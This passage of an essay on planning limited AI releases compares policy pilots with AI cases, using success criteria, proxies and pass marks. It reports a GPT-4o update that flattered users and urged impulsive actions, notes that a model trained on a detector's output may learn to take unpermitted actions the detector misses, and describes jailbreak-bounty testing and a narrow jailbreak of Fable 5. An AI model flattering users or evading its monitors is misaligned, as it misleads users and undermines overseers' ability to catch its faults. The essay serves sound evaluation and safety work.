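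By November 2015, however, the Department of Health was reconsidering whether to move so quickly. Decisions that look final can be reopened, so there is good reason to keep measuring effects after a rollout is announced. A developer might likewise keep comparing the new model with the current one even when its executives consider the release date settled.

### Political success

Checkland, Hammond and colleagues argue in *'Success' in policy piloting* that the measure used so far, whether a pilot could answer a question in time for somebody to act on the answer, is too narrow. They say a pilot can also succeed or fail politically, meaning in its effect on who gets power and resources. They judge a pilot's launch, outcomes and longer-term effects, each in both programme and political terms.

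They apply this to the Vanguards, 50 sites in the English NHS that received £329 million between 2015 and 2018 to integrate health and care services more closely. NHS England, which ran the programme, had all 50 running within about six months of choosing the first ones. Emergency hospital admissions fell only slightly, towards the end and mostly at sites working with care homes, and the length of hospital stays did not change. NHS England had wanted to develop standard models that other areas could copy, but only the care-home model spread widely.

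The Vanguards did much better politically. The head of NHS England used them to argue that the health service could change quickly and deserved more money, and a new five-year funding deal followed in 2018. The NHS's 2019 long-term plan again presented the programme as a success, with a chart from an internal evaluation that NHS England had not published. Checkland and colleagues count the extra funding as a political success for NHS England. They may be right, but the timing alone doesn't prove that this argument led to the deal.

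The political use of the pilots also had a downside. About a year into the programme, before there were any clear benefits, NHS England began asking areas that wanted money from a different fund how they planned to adopt the new models. Checkland and colleagues suggest that early claims of success may have hindered the work of learning from the pilots and spreading them.

An AI developer can benefit in similar ways. A limited stage may persuade a government that the company is careful, bring in large customers and create excitement about a model that few people can use. These are real benefits, and it would be odd to call a stage a complete failure because it missed one declared goal. But they don't make the model safer to release. The developer should list them separately from the success criterion, or it will be tempted to let 30 enthusiastic new partners offset a bad result on unpermitted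 actions.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, could have been meant to give defenders a head start over attackers, to teach Anthropic about safeguards, or to test whether a model this capable was ready for general release.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, describes a limited release of Mythos Preview for defence. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long. It gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped eventually to offer other models of the same class widely, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous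 outputs.

Anthropic did much of its learning about those safeguards outside Glasswing, whose vetted defenders could not have taught it much about how attackers would behave. About a week after the announcement, it publicly released Claude Opus 4.7, a model with weaker hacking skills. Anthropic said it would learn from the use of the new safeguards on that model before broadly releasing anything like Mythos.

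Anthropic's general safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction on Mythos Preview either, according to the system card (the technical report that accompanies the model). Readers who wanted to know what would end the restriction therefore had to rely on what Anthropic said about safeguards.

On 22 May Anthropic published the first results from Glasswing, whose roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned open-source software itself. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found that about 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating. Repairs were much slower. Of an estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, 75 had been patched. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers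 had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

These are sensible things to measure for a project meant to give defenders a head start. The patching figure is the most important, since attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders know about but haven't fixed. Anthropic tied general release to better safeguards, but it could have tied it to patching, for example by promising not to release any model of this class until maintainers had fixed 80% of the serious flaws reported to them.

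There were good reasons for this approach. If the safeguards worked, the public would not be able to use the model to attack unpatched software. Waiting would not have protected defenders for long, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But the approach also meant that Glasswing's main results could hardly have stopped a general release. It is also unclear whether those results favored delay or a faster release. If partners had found 100,000 flaws, one person could have argued for delay because the model was so dangerous, and another for speed because so many more defenders needed it.

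### From "yet to develop" to "robust enough"

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and said the safeguards were now robust enough. Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version.

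The week between those two statements may not be as bad as it looks, because Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch and may have finished the last important tests that week. But it had not published a definition of "robust enough", so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met a standard set earlier or whether the company had looked at the results and then decided they were good enough.

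The evidence it gave for the release came mainly from tests of the safeguards. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a less capable model. Outside testers who were offered rewards for breaking the classifiers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. In another outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when testers added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK government's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

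These tests could have stopped the release. If testers had found an easy universal jailbreak in the first hour, Anthropic would very probably have waited. It is much harder to say what it would have done with results between that and finding nothing. The institute's partial progress was not enough to delay the launch, and Anthropic did not state in the launch announcement how much progress would have been enough.

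Three days after the launch, a different finding did halt access. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws. When the US government learned of their report, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

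The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary described the intervening two weeks as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That description gives little indication of what would trigger another suspension.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that companies and governments had no agreed standard for deciding how serious a jailbreak is or when to act on one. Anthropic had begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. If such a scale had been in place before 9 June, Anthropic and the government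 might still have disagreed about the Amazon report, but the dispute would have been over what score to give.

Glasswing is best understood as the early implementation of a defensive programme that also involved some demonstration and learning. It was not a temporary stage on the way to general release. In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into a larger programme for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that is again open only to vetted organisations, while the public can use the same underlying model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. The project helped defenders a good deal, although patching lagged far behind. Anthropic did not present it as a test of readiness for general release, and it would have been a poor one.

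### Naming the result that would halt expansion

In a useful thought experiment, Ettelt and Mays ask officials to imagine that independent evaluators have just sent them unfavourable findings about their pilot. Would they work with the findings, or would they argue that the research was flawed or that local managers had carried out the policy badly? A developer can try the same exercise before the limited stage begins, using a specific number for the unfavourable result.

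If the current model again takes 40 unpermitted actions in 10,000 tasks, the new one can take at most 10 in the same number and still meet the criterion, so a count of 11 would halt expansion. Before the first organisation gets access, someone should ask the safety board what it would do if the count were 11 on the last day of week eight and a competitor had just launched. If the board would still keep access limited, the stage is a real test. If it would want to discuss the matter first, then either the criterion is wrong or the decision to release has already been made, and the developer has learned of the problem eight weeks early.

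The result also has to be one that could plausibly occur, which rules out a promise to stop if any of the 200 vetted organisations uses the model for a cyberattack.

If nobody can name a plausible result that would keep access limited, the developer can still run the stage, but it should call the stage early access and say which smaller decisions the results will inform. For example, it might commit to hiring more reviewers before admitting another customer if fault reports go unanswered for more than two days.

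## Choosing the outcome to measure

A developer has to decide what to measure before it can specify which result would keep access limited. The developer with 200 organisations will collect dozens of figures in eight weeks, from crashes to customer satisfaction, and some will probably improve while others get worse.

The *primary outcome* is the measure, or one of the few measures, used to make the decision. For this developer it is the rate of unpermitted actions. *Secondary outcomes*, such as which kinds of task lead to most of the unpermitted actions, help to explain the primary result or suggest what to study next. Good secondary results don't make up for failing on the primary outcome.

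A *proxy* replaces an outcome that is slow or laborious to observe. For example, the developer could count customer complaints instead of searching its logs for unpermitted actions. This would be much less work, but customers complain only about what they notice, so a model whose mistakes were hard to spot would score well.

A *guardrail measure* is a statistic that must not get worse while the developer pursues the primary outcome. (The cyber guardrails in Argon are safeguards rather than statistics.) A model could avoid unpermitted actions by constantly asking for permission or giving up on difficult tasks, so sensible guardrail measures would be how often it interrupts its user and the share of tasks it finishes.

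### The arithmetic of many outcomes

The simplest remedy for the 40% chance of a false success among 20 measures is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each measure must then pass at the 0.125% level instead of 2.5%, and the chance of any false success falls to about 2.5%.

The correction also makes real improvements harder to detect. Suppose the new model is better on one measure, and a single test would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Under the stricter standard for 20 tests, that chance falls to about 41%. A developer can avoid this loss by naming one primary outcome.

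The success criteria could require a model to succeed on every one of several outcomes. This does not raise the rate of false successes, but a good model may fail by bad luck. With four independent outcomes and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement on each, a model that improves on all four has a $0.8^4$, or about 41%, chance of passing.

Checking many guardrail measures makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer checks ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model will set off at least one alarm about 40% of the time. A sensible response to an alarm is to repeat the check on new data before drawing a conclusion. With little data, however, a check can easily miss a real deterioration, so a finding of "no significant worsening" may be weak evidence that nothing got worse.

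### Work and marriage in the negative income tax experiments

From 1968 into the early 1980s, the US government funded four large experiments with a negative income tax, a guaranteed payment that shrinks as a family earns more. With a guarantee of $4,000 a year and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, a family earning $3,000 would receive $2,500. Politicians worried that people would stop working, so the researchers made work effort the main planned outcome and randomly assigned families to receive payments or serve as controls.

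People in the negative income tax experiments worked less, but few stopped working altogether. *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments* (Robins, 1985) put the average reduction at about two weeks of full-time work a year for husbands, three for wives and single mothers, and four for young people. Congress had never agreed how large a reduction would be too large, so supporters could call this modest while opponents called it expensive.

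The effect on marriages became more famous. In the largest experiment, which enrolled about 4,800 families in Seattle and Denver, the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld found that black and white couples who were eligible for payments broke up at a rate roughly 40% to 60% higher than control couples, although the effect was weakest under the most generous plans. The researchers suggested that the payments made it easier for an unhappy spouse to leave, but that larger payments also relieved some of the financial strain on a marriage.

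Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped develop President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed income, said in 1978 that the results had changed his mind. The marriage finding became one of the best-known arguments against the policy.

Twelve years later, in *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income-Maintenance Experiment*, Cain and Wissoker (1990) separated the effect of the payments from the effect of the job counselling and subsidised training that some families had also been offered. They focused on couples with children, the main group that a national programme would have served, and concluded that the payments had no significant effect on break-ups. Hannan and Tuma defended their original finding in the same journal, and the two sides never agreed.

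Marriage break-up would have made a good guardrail measure, because many people who were willing to accept a little less work would not have accepted a policy that broke up families. If the researchers and the government had treated it as a guardrail from the start, they could have decided in advance which couples to include and how to handle the training. The later dispute was partly about those two choices.

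The case also complicates the principle that unplanned evidence of harm should count for more than unplanned evidence of benefit. Such evidence can be wrong, and here it influenced politics for over a decade before anyone published a thorough challenge. An AI developer can usually check sooner, by pausing expansion and testing for the suspected harm on new tasks within weeks. Weak evidence is enough to justify a pause, but a developer should have stronger evidence before abandoning a useful model.

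### What the Oregon lottery could not decide

In the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, researchers planned their outcome measures much more carefully, and people still disagreed about what the results meant. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more adults in part of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Around 90,000 people signed up, and the state held a lottery for the chance to apply.

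*The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) reported on 12,229 people interviewed and examined about two years after the lottery. The researchers archived their analysis plan before comparing winners and losers. Winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only about 24 percentage points, because many winners never enrolled and some losers got coverage another way. To estimate the effect of coverage itself, the researchers essentially divided the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by 0.24.

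| Outcome | Rate in the control group | Estimated effect of Medicaid, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.3 (−7.2 to 4.5) |
| High total cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.4 (−7.8 to 2.9) |
| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | 5.1% | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) |
| Positive screen for depression | 30.0% | −9.2 (−16.7 to −1.6) |
| Medical spending above 30% of income | 5.5% | −4.5 (−8.3 to −0.7) |

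Opponents of expanding Medicaid pointed to the first three rows and said that the programme cost a great deal without measurably improving physical health. Supporters cited the last two rows and argued that depression is an illness too, and that insurance exists to protect people from ruinous bills.

Because the researchers had fixed their plan in advance, neither side could plausibly accuse them of searching for good results or hiding bad ones. But the sample was still too small to rule out large effects. The interval for high blood pressure includes a fall of 7.2 percentage points, which would have removed over 40% of cases. The researchers also calculated how much blood sugar should have fallen. Medicaid raised the share of people taking diabetes medication by 5.4 percentage points, and such medication typically lowers glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, by about one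 percentage point. The average across the whole group should therefore have fallen by only about 0.05 percentage points, too little for the study to detect.

Researchers also could not use the plan to determine what Medicaid was for. The result was disappointing if the programme's main purpose is to lower blood pressure within two years, but good if it is to prevent financial disaster. Researchers can measure both outcomes, but someone responsible for the policy has to say how much each one matters, which is much easier to do honestly before the results are known. A developer faces the same choice if it expects its model to save customers time but also to make new kinds of mistakes.

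### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI had many favourable figures about an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, but no launch test for its most important fault, sycophancy, which means trying too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

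OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect a great many of them.

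The company had tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that test subjects such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's behaviour in conversation. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Results from both generally looked good. Experts inside the company also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off.

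OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process did not include a measure of it. The experts were mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI relied on its good metrics despite the experts' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

User approval was a poor proxy in this case because people often enjoy flattery that is bad for them. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both as a new reward in training the update and as a measure in its A/B tests, and a model trained to win approval is likely to win it in a test. Adding more users to the A/B tests would have measured their approval more precisely but would not have shown whether they were approving of the wrong thing.

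OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. This was an improvement, but OpenAI did not say how many uneasy testers it would take to block a launch, or who would decide if testers disagreed. Some testers will dislike almost any change of tone, so giving each of them a veto would also block good updates. It would be better to ask testers what feels wrong and then test for it. In this case, testers could have given both versions a few hundred prompts in which the user was plainly mistaken and counted how often each version agreed.

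### Minutes saved in Whitehall

The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, also relied heavily on users' opinions. The largest ran for three months from 30 September 2024, with licences for 20,000 government employees. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, called this a "significant productivity boost", equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year.

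The 26-minute figure came from a survey near the end of the trial. Users estimated their daily time saving by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes and averaged the results. The survey had no comparison group.

Only 7,115 people answered the survey, but the press release applied their average to all 20,000. Those who answered were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas usage data showed that around a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who did not reply saved half as much time as those who did, the overall average would be about 18 minutes.

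The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 of the licences, asked staff to record each use of Copilot for a week, and 300 returned usable diaries. Of these, 72% were satisfied with the tool. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), evaluators adjusted the time savings that staff reported. If someone had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. They also watched a few people do short tasks with and without Copilot, and an analyst who did not know which results were produced with Copilot marked them for accuracy out of 5.

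| Task | Reported hours saved per task | After adjustment | Observed minutes, with and without Copilot | Accuracy, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 |

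Copilot saved time on summaries in both the diaries and the observations. For data analysis, people reported saving time in their diaries but were slower and less accurate when evaluators watched them. Time alone is a poor measure, because Copilot users finished their presentations sooner but did much worse work. The observations covered only six people with Copilot and five without, so differences in skill could explain much of the difference in results.

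The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. The headline of Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported this as "no productivity improvement", although the article itself reported the finding correctly. The evaluators had collected little data on the question because it was not a key aim. They listed productivity among their three themes, but the questions under that heading were about time saved and extra work created. Nobody had properly measured whether staff produced more or better work, so the trial cannot show that Copilot failed to raise productivity.

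The value of time saved as a proxy depends on what people do with it. Some staff told interviewers that they spent it on more strategic work, while others used it for training or a lunchtime walk. The government can't count time spent on a walk towards shorter queues for public services, even if it is time well spent.

A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), improved the comparison but still relied on a proxy, people's own estimates of the time they saved. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without licences, adjusted for differences such as grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The department had not assigned licences at random or collected data beforehand. The trial covered central office staff, whose output is often hard to count, but evaluators could still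 have asked someone to mark samples of their work without knowing who had used Copilot.

According to Microsoft, nine of the 12 departments in the large trial kept their licences, and the government later expanded to 31,000 licences. These decisions may have been right, since saving even a few minutes a day could be worth the price of a licence. But the figure ministers publicised was weaker evidence than either the comparison with non-users or the marked tasks.

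### Better decisions and the same patients

Researchers studied nearly the same AI tool twice at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, using a different primary outcome each time. Together, the studies allow an unusually clear comparison between a proxy and the outcome it stands for. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician makes the final decision.

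The earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, which Penda had randomly given to half the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, judged the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

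The researchers had four primary outcomes, so they corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant, here to 5%. With four tests, the procedure compares the smallest p-value with 1.25%, the next with 2.5%, then 3.75% and finally 5%. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. The p-value for ordering tests was the largest, at 3.4%, so all four results passed. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which holds every test to 1.25%, the result for ordering tests would have failed. A developer with several primary outcomes should therefore name its correction in advance too.

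The study could not confirm that fewer errors made patients healthier. About eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and around 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The doctors on the panel also judged errors from written records alone, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent drop in errors may reflect better record-keeping.

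Korom and colleagues found two other measures that could have misled them. When GPT-4.1 judged the records instead of doctors, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%. They suggested Goodhart's law as a possible reason, since clinicians were already adjusting their notes in response to a similar model. The other measure was whether patients sought care elsewhere, which can be a sign of failed treatment. Only 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines did so, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Patients who expect a prescription may be happier to get one, even if they don't need it. If Penda had used this measure as its main outcome, it could have rewarded overprescription.

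For the later trial, researchers chose an outcome much closer to what patients care about. Before the results were in, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's leaders, told GeekWire that the question was whether the tool reduced treatment failures, such as unresolved symptoms, emergency admissions and deaths.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit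 on this outcome.

The proxy improved again, with the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher in the AI group across 2,000 visits reviewed by an expert panel. Several things could explain why treatment failures did not clearly fall as well. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and clinicians fully followed the AI's advice in only about a fifth of the 1,000 red-alert cases the panel examined. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, Penda would avoid about 2,000 a year across its 400,000 annual visits, but the data are also compatible with a slight increase in failures.

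Without a declared primary outcome, it would have been easy to present the trial as a clear success. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported the better decisions in its headline. Michigan Public (2026) described a clinician who credited the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. Both accounts may be accurate, but one successful case can't show how often the tool helps or misleads people.

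Among the secondary outcomes, Agweyu and colleagues also reported nine comparisons of how clinicians handled infections, high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition. Only one was significant, and it looked bad for the tool, because fewer patients in the AI group were classified as at risk of diabetes. The researchers suggested that the tool had helped clinicians recognise that some of these patients already had the disease. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers did not correct for multiple testing, and nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

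The most important gap concerns safety. Deaths and hospital admissions were rare, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The confidence interval for the odds of these events with AI assistance ran from 70% lower to 94% higher, so the data could not rule out that the odds nearly doubled. The trial's summary describes the AI assistance as safe, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to it. But the researchers acknowledged the uncertainty and said they had not set a safety standard for the comparison in advance.

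The trial's investigators had considered making serious adverse events a second primary outcome after the trial began, but simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. They defined treatment failure to include everything from a return visit with unresolved symptoms to a death, which made the outcome common enough to study. But mild events make up most of such a composite outcome. At most 31 of the 196 treatment failures could have involved a death or hospital admission.

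### Choosing measures for the 200 organisations

The hypothetical developer should measure harm and benefit separately, with unpermitted actions as the primary outcome and finished tasks and interruptions as guardrail measures. If it instead combined them in a single score, with one point for each finished task and minus ten for each unpermitted action, a new model that finished 500 more tasks in 10,000 but took 30 more unpermitted actions would score 200 points higher. If the developer also wants to advertise that the model saves time, it needs to test that separately, preferably with work that someone else marks blind.

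The developer also has to check its proxy. Nobody can read the logs of every task, so the developer will probably use an automated detector to find unpermitted actions. Suppose the detector flags 15 of 10,000 tasks, all correctly, and people then read a random 1,000 of the unflagged tasks and find two more with unpermitted actions. This suggests that the detector missed about 20 in total, more than it caught. The developer should run the same check on the current model, because the comparison will be misleading if the new model's unpermitted actions are harder to detect. It should also avoid training the new model on the detector's output, or the model may learn to take unpermitted actions that the detector misses.

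Finally, the plan should name people who can raise concerns even when the measured results are good, such as three experienced testers from outside the team that built the model. If any of them has a serious concern, they write it down, and the developer designs a quick test for that specific fault. The safety board must then answer the concern in writing before access widens. The testers can delay a release this way, but their enthusiasm can't make up for a failed primary outcome.

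## Compared with what, and how good is good enough

Suppose the developer with 200 organisations counts 15 unpermitted actions in 10,000 tasks. The safety board cannot tell from that number alone whether to widen access. On the same tasks, the current public model might take 40 such actions, a rival's model 10, and office staff working by hand 5. The new model would take far fewer unpermitted actions than the current one, but more than the rival's model or the staff.

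### What to compare the model with

Most social policy trials compare a programme with no programme, or with the services people would otherwise receive. The developer could do the same by asking some teams to work without an AI model. This is the right comparison if most customers have never used such a model, but it is awkward to run because people work more slowly than the model and make different kinds of mistakes.

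The easiest comparison is with the previous model, since the developer has its logs and can run both models on the same tasks. But the previous model may have been poor. A more capable model can also do more damage per failure, so an equal failure rate may mean a higher risk. If the old model could not break into a hospital's network and the new one can, the new one has to refuse requests to do so more reliably.

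A rival's model is a relevant comparison because customers who can't get the new model may use the rival's instead. But the developer can't see the rival's logs, and the rival's standards may be low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

A fixed level, such as 20 unpermitted actions in 10,000 tasks, doesn't depend on how well anyone else is doing, but how strict it is depends on the difficulty of the tasks. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests on an easy test might refuse 60% on a hard one, so the criterion has to specify the test as well as the number.

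The developer can combine two of these. It could require the new model to take unpermitted actions at no more than half the current model's rate, and no more than 20 times in 10,000 tasks. If the current model took 60 unpermitted actions in 10,000 tasks during the limited stage, half would be 30, but the new model would still have to stay at or below 20.

### Better, or no worse

A new model doesn't have to improve on every measure. The developer wants it to take fewer unpermitted actions, but may accept results about as good as before on guardrail measures, such as the share of tasks the model fails to finish.

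Statisticians call the first test a superiority test and the second a non-inferiority test. Let *d* be the rate of some bad outcome with the new model minus the rate with the old one. The new model is superior if the upper end of the confidence interval for *d* is below zero. It is non-inferior if the upper end is below a margin *m*, the largest increase in the rate the developer has decided to tolerate.

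Suppose the developer will accept an increase of up to 1 percentage point in unfinished tasks. These are some possible results:

| 95% confidence interval for the change, in percentage points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.2 to −0.2 | Superior |
| −0.4 to 0.8 | Non-inferior |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Non-inferior, although slightly worse |
| −0.4 to 1.2 | Undecided |
| 1.1 to 2.3 | Worse by more than the margin |

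When a result is undecided, the data are compatible with a deterioration larger than the developer said it would accept. People often report such a result as "no significant difference" because the interval includes zero, and assume that nothing got worse. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult had this problem with deaths and hospital admissions, for which nobody had set a margin beforehand.

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials when an effective treatment already exists and it would be wrong to give patients a placebo. Suppose the existing drug saves 10 more lives per 100 patients than a placebo. If the margin, meaning how much worse the new drug is allowed to be, were 10 deaths per 100, a drug barely better than a placebo could pass. Researchers therefore often choose a margin that preserves at least half of the known benefit, which here means a margin of no more than 5. US law applies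 a similar idea to Medicare's trials of new ways to pay for care, which can expand if, for example, they cut spending without reducing quality.

Small permitted losses can add up when a developer replaces its models often. If each new model is allowed to leave 1 percentage point more tasks unfinished than the last, four releases in a year could raise the unfinished share by 4 points without any of them failing the test. To prevent this, the developer could also compare every release with one older model kept as a permanent reference.

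### Deriving a pass mark from the stakes

How sure the developer should be before widening access depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Let $L_w$ be the loss from widening access to a model that is not safe enough, $L_h$ the loss from holding back a model that is safe enough, and *p* the probability that the model is safe enough.

The expected loss from widening access is $(1-p)L_w$, and the expected loss from holding back is $pL_h$. Widening is the better choice if

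$$(1-p)L_w < pL_h, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{L_w}{L_w+L_h}.$$

In the earlier calculation, a general release would earn the developer 10 million dollars if the model was sound and cost it 30 million if it was faulty. The required probability of the model being sound is therefore 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. The developer thought this probability was 80%, so releasing at once looked slightly profitable.

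That calculation left out harm to anyone other than the developer. Suppose the total loss from a faulty release, including harm to customers and the public, would be 990 million dollars, while holding back a sound model would still cost 10 million. The ratio is now 99 to 1, and the developer should widen access only if it is more than 99% sure that the model is safe enough.

The limited stage in that example was not good enough to provide such assurance. It would catch three faults in four and never raise a false alarm. After a stage with no sign of trouble, the probability that the model was sound would rise from 80% to

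$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\times0.25}\approx 94\%.$$

This is well above 75% but below 99%, which would require the stage to catch about 96% of faults. A developer that does this calculation in advance may find that no result from its planned eight-week stage could justify a general release, and that it needs a longer stage or better tests.

The formula doesn't define "safe enough", so the developer needs to justify the pass mark separately. It could justify requiring half the current rate of unpermitted actions if it expects customers to give the better model twice as many tasks, because the total number of unpermitted actions would then stay the same. If it expects them to give the model more sensitive work as well, it should require a larger reduction.

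Both losses are hard to estimate. Holding back usually means delaying the model rather than giving it up, which reduces $L_h$, and a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw a bad release, which reduces $L_w$. When $L_w$ is much larger than $L_h$, the risk one should tolerate is roughly $L_h/L_w$, so doubling the estimate of $L_w$ halves the tolerable risk.

The developer bears most of the loss from a delay, while strangers may bear most of the loss from a cyberattack. A company that counts only its own losses could honestly conclude that 75% is enough when the public would want 99%. If it writes down its estimates, other people can at least see whose losses it counted.

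### Pass marks at two prisons

In a social impact bond, investors pay for a social programme, and the government repays them with a return only if the programme meets its target. The first bond began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in England. Seventeen investors put up about £5 million for a service that supported men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year. The outcome measure was the number of reconvictions for offences committed in the year after release.

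The contract had two pass marks. The government would pay the investors for any group of about 1,000 men with at least 10% fewer reconvictions than a comparison group. If no group reached 10%, it would still pay at the end for a reduction of at least 7.5% across all the groups combined. The combined mark could be lower because chance affects a larger sample less.

Independent assessors built the comparison group from national police records, matching each Peterborough prisoner with up to ten similar men from other prisons. Early official figures had compared Peterborough with the national trend instead, and showed a larger gap than the matched comparison later did. The matching still could not account for anything the police did not record, such as whether a man had a family to go home to.

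In August 2014 the assessors reported that the first group had 8.4% fewer reconvictions than its comparison group. This was below the 10% mark, so the investors received no payment at that stage. The second group's reduction was 9.7%, and the combined reduction was 9.0%. In 2017 the investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year. Without a contract, people could have argued for years about whether 8.4% was a success.

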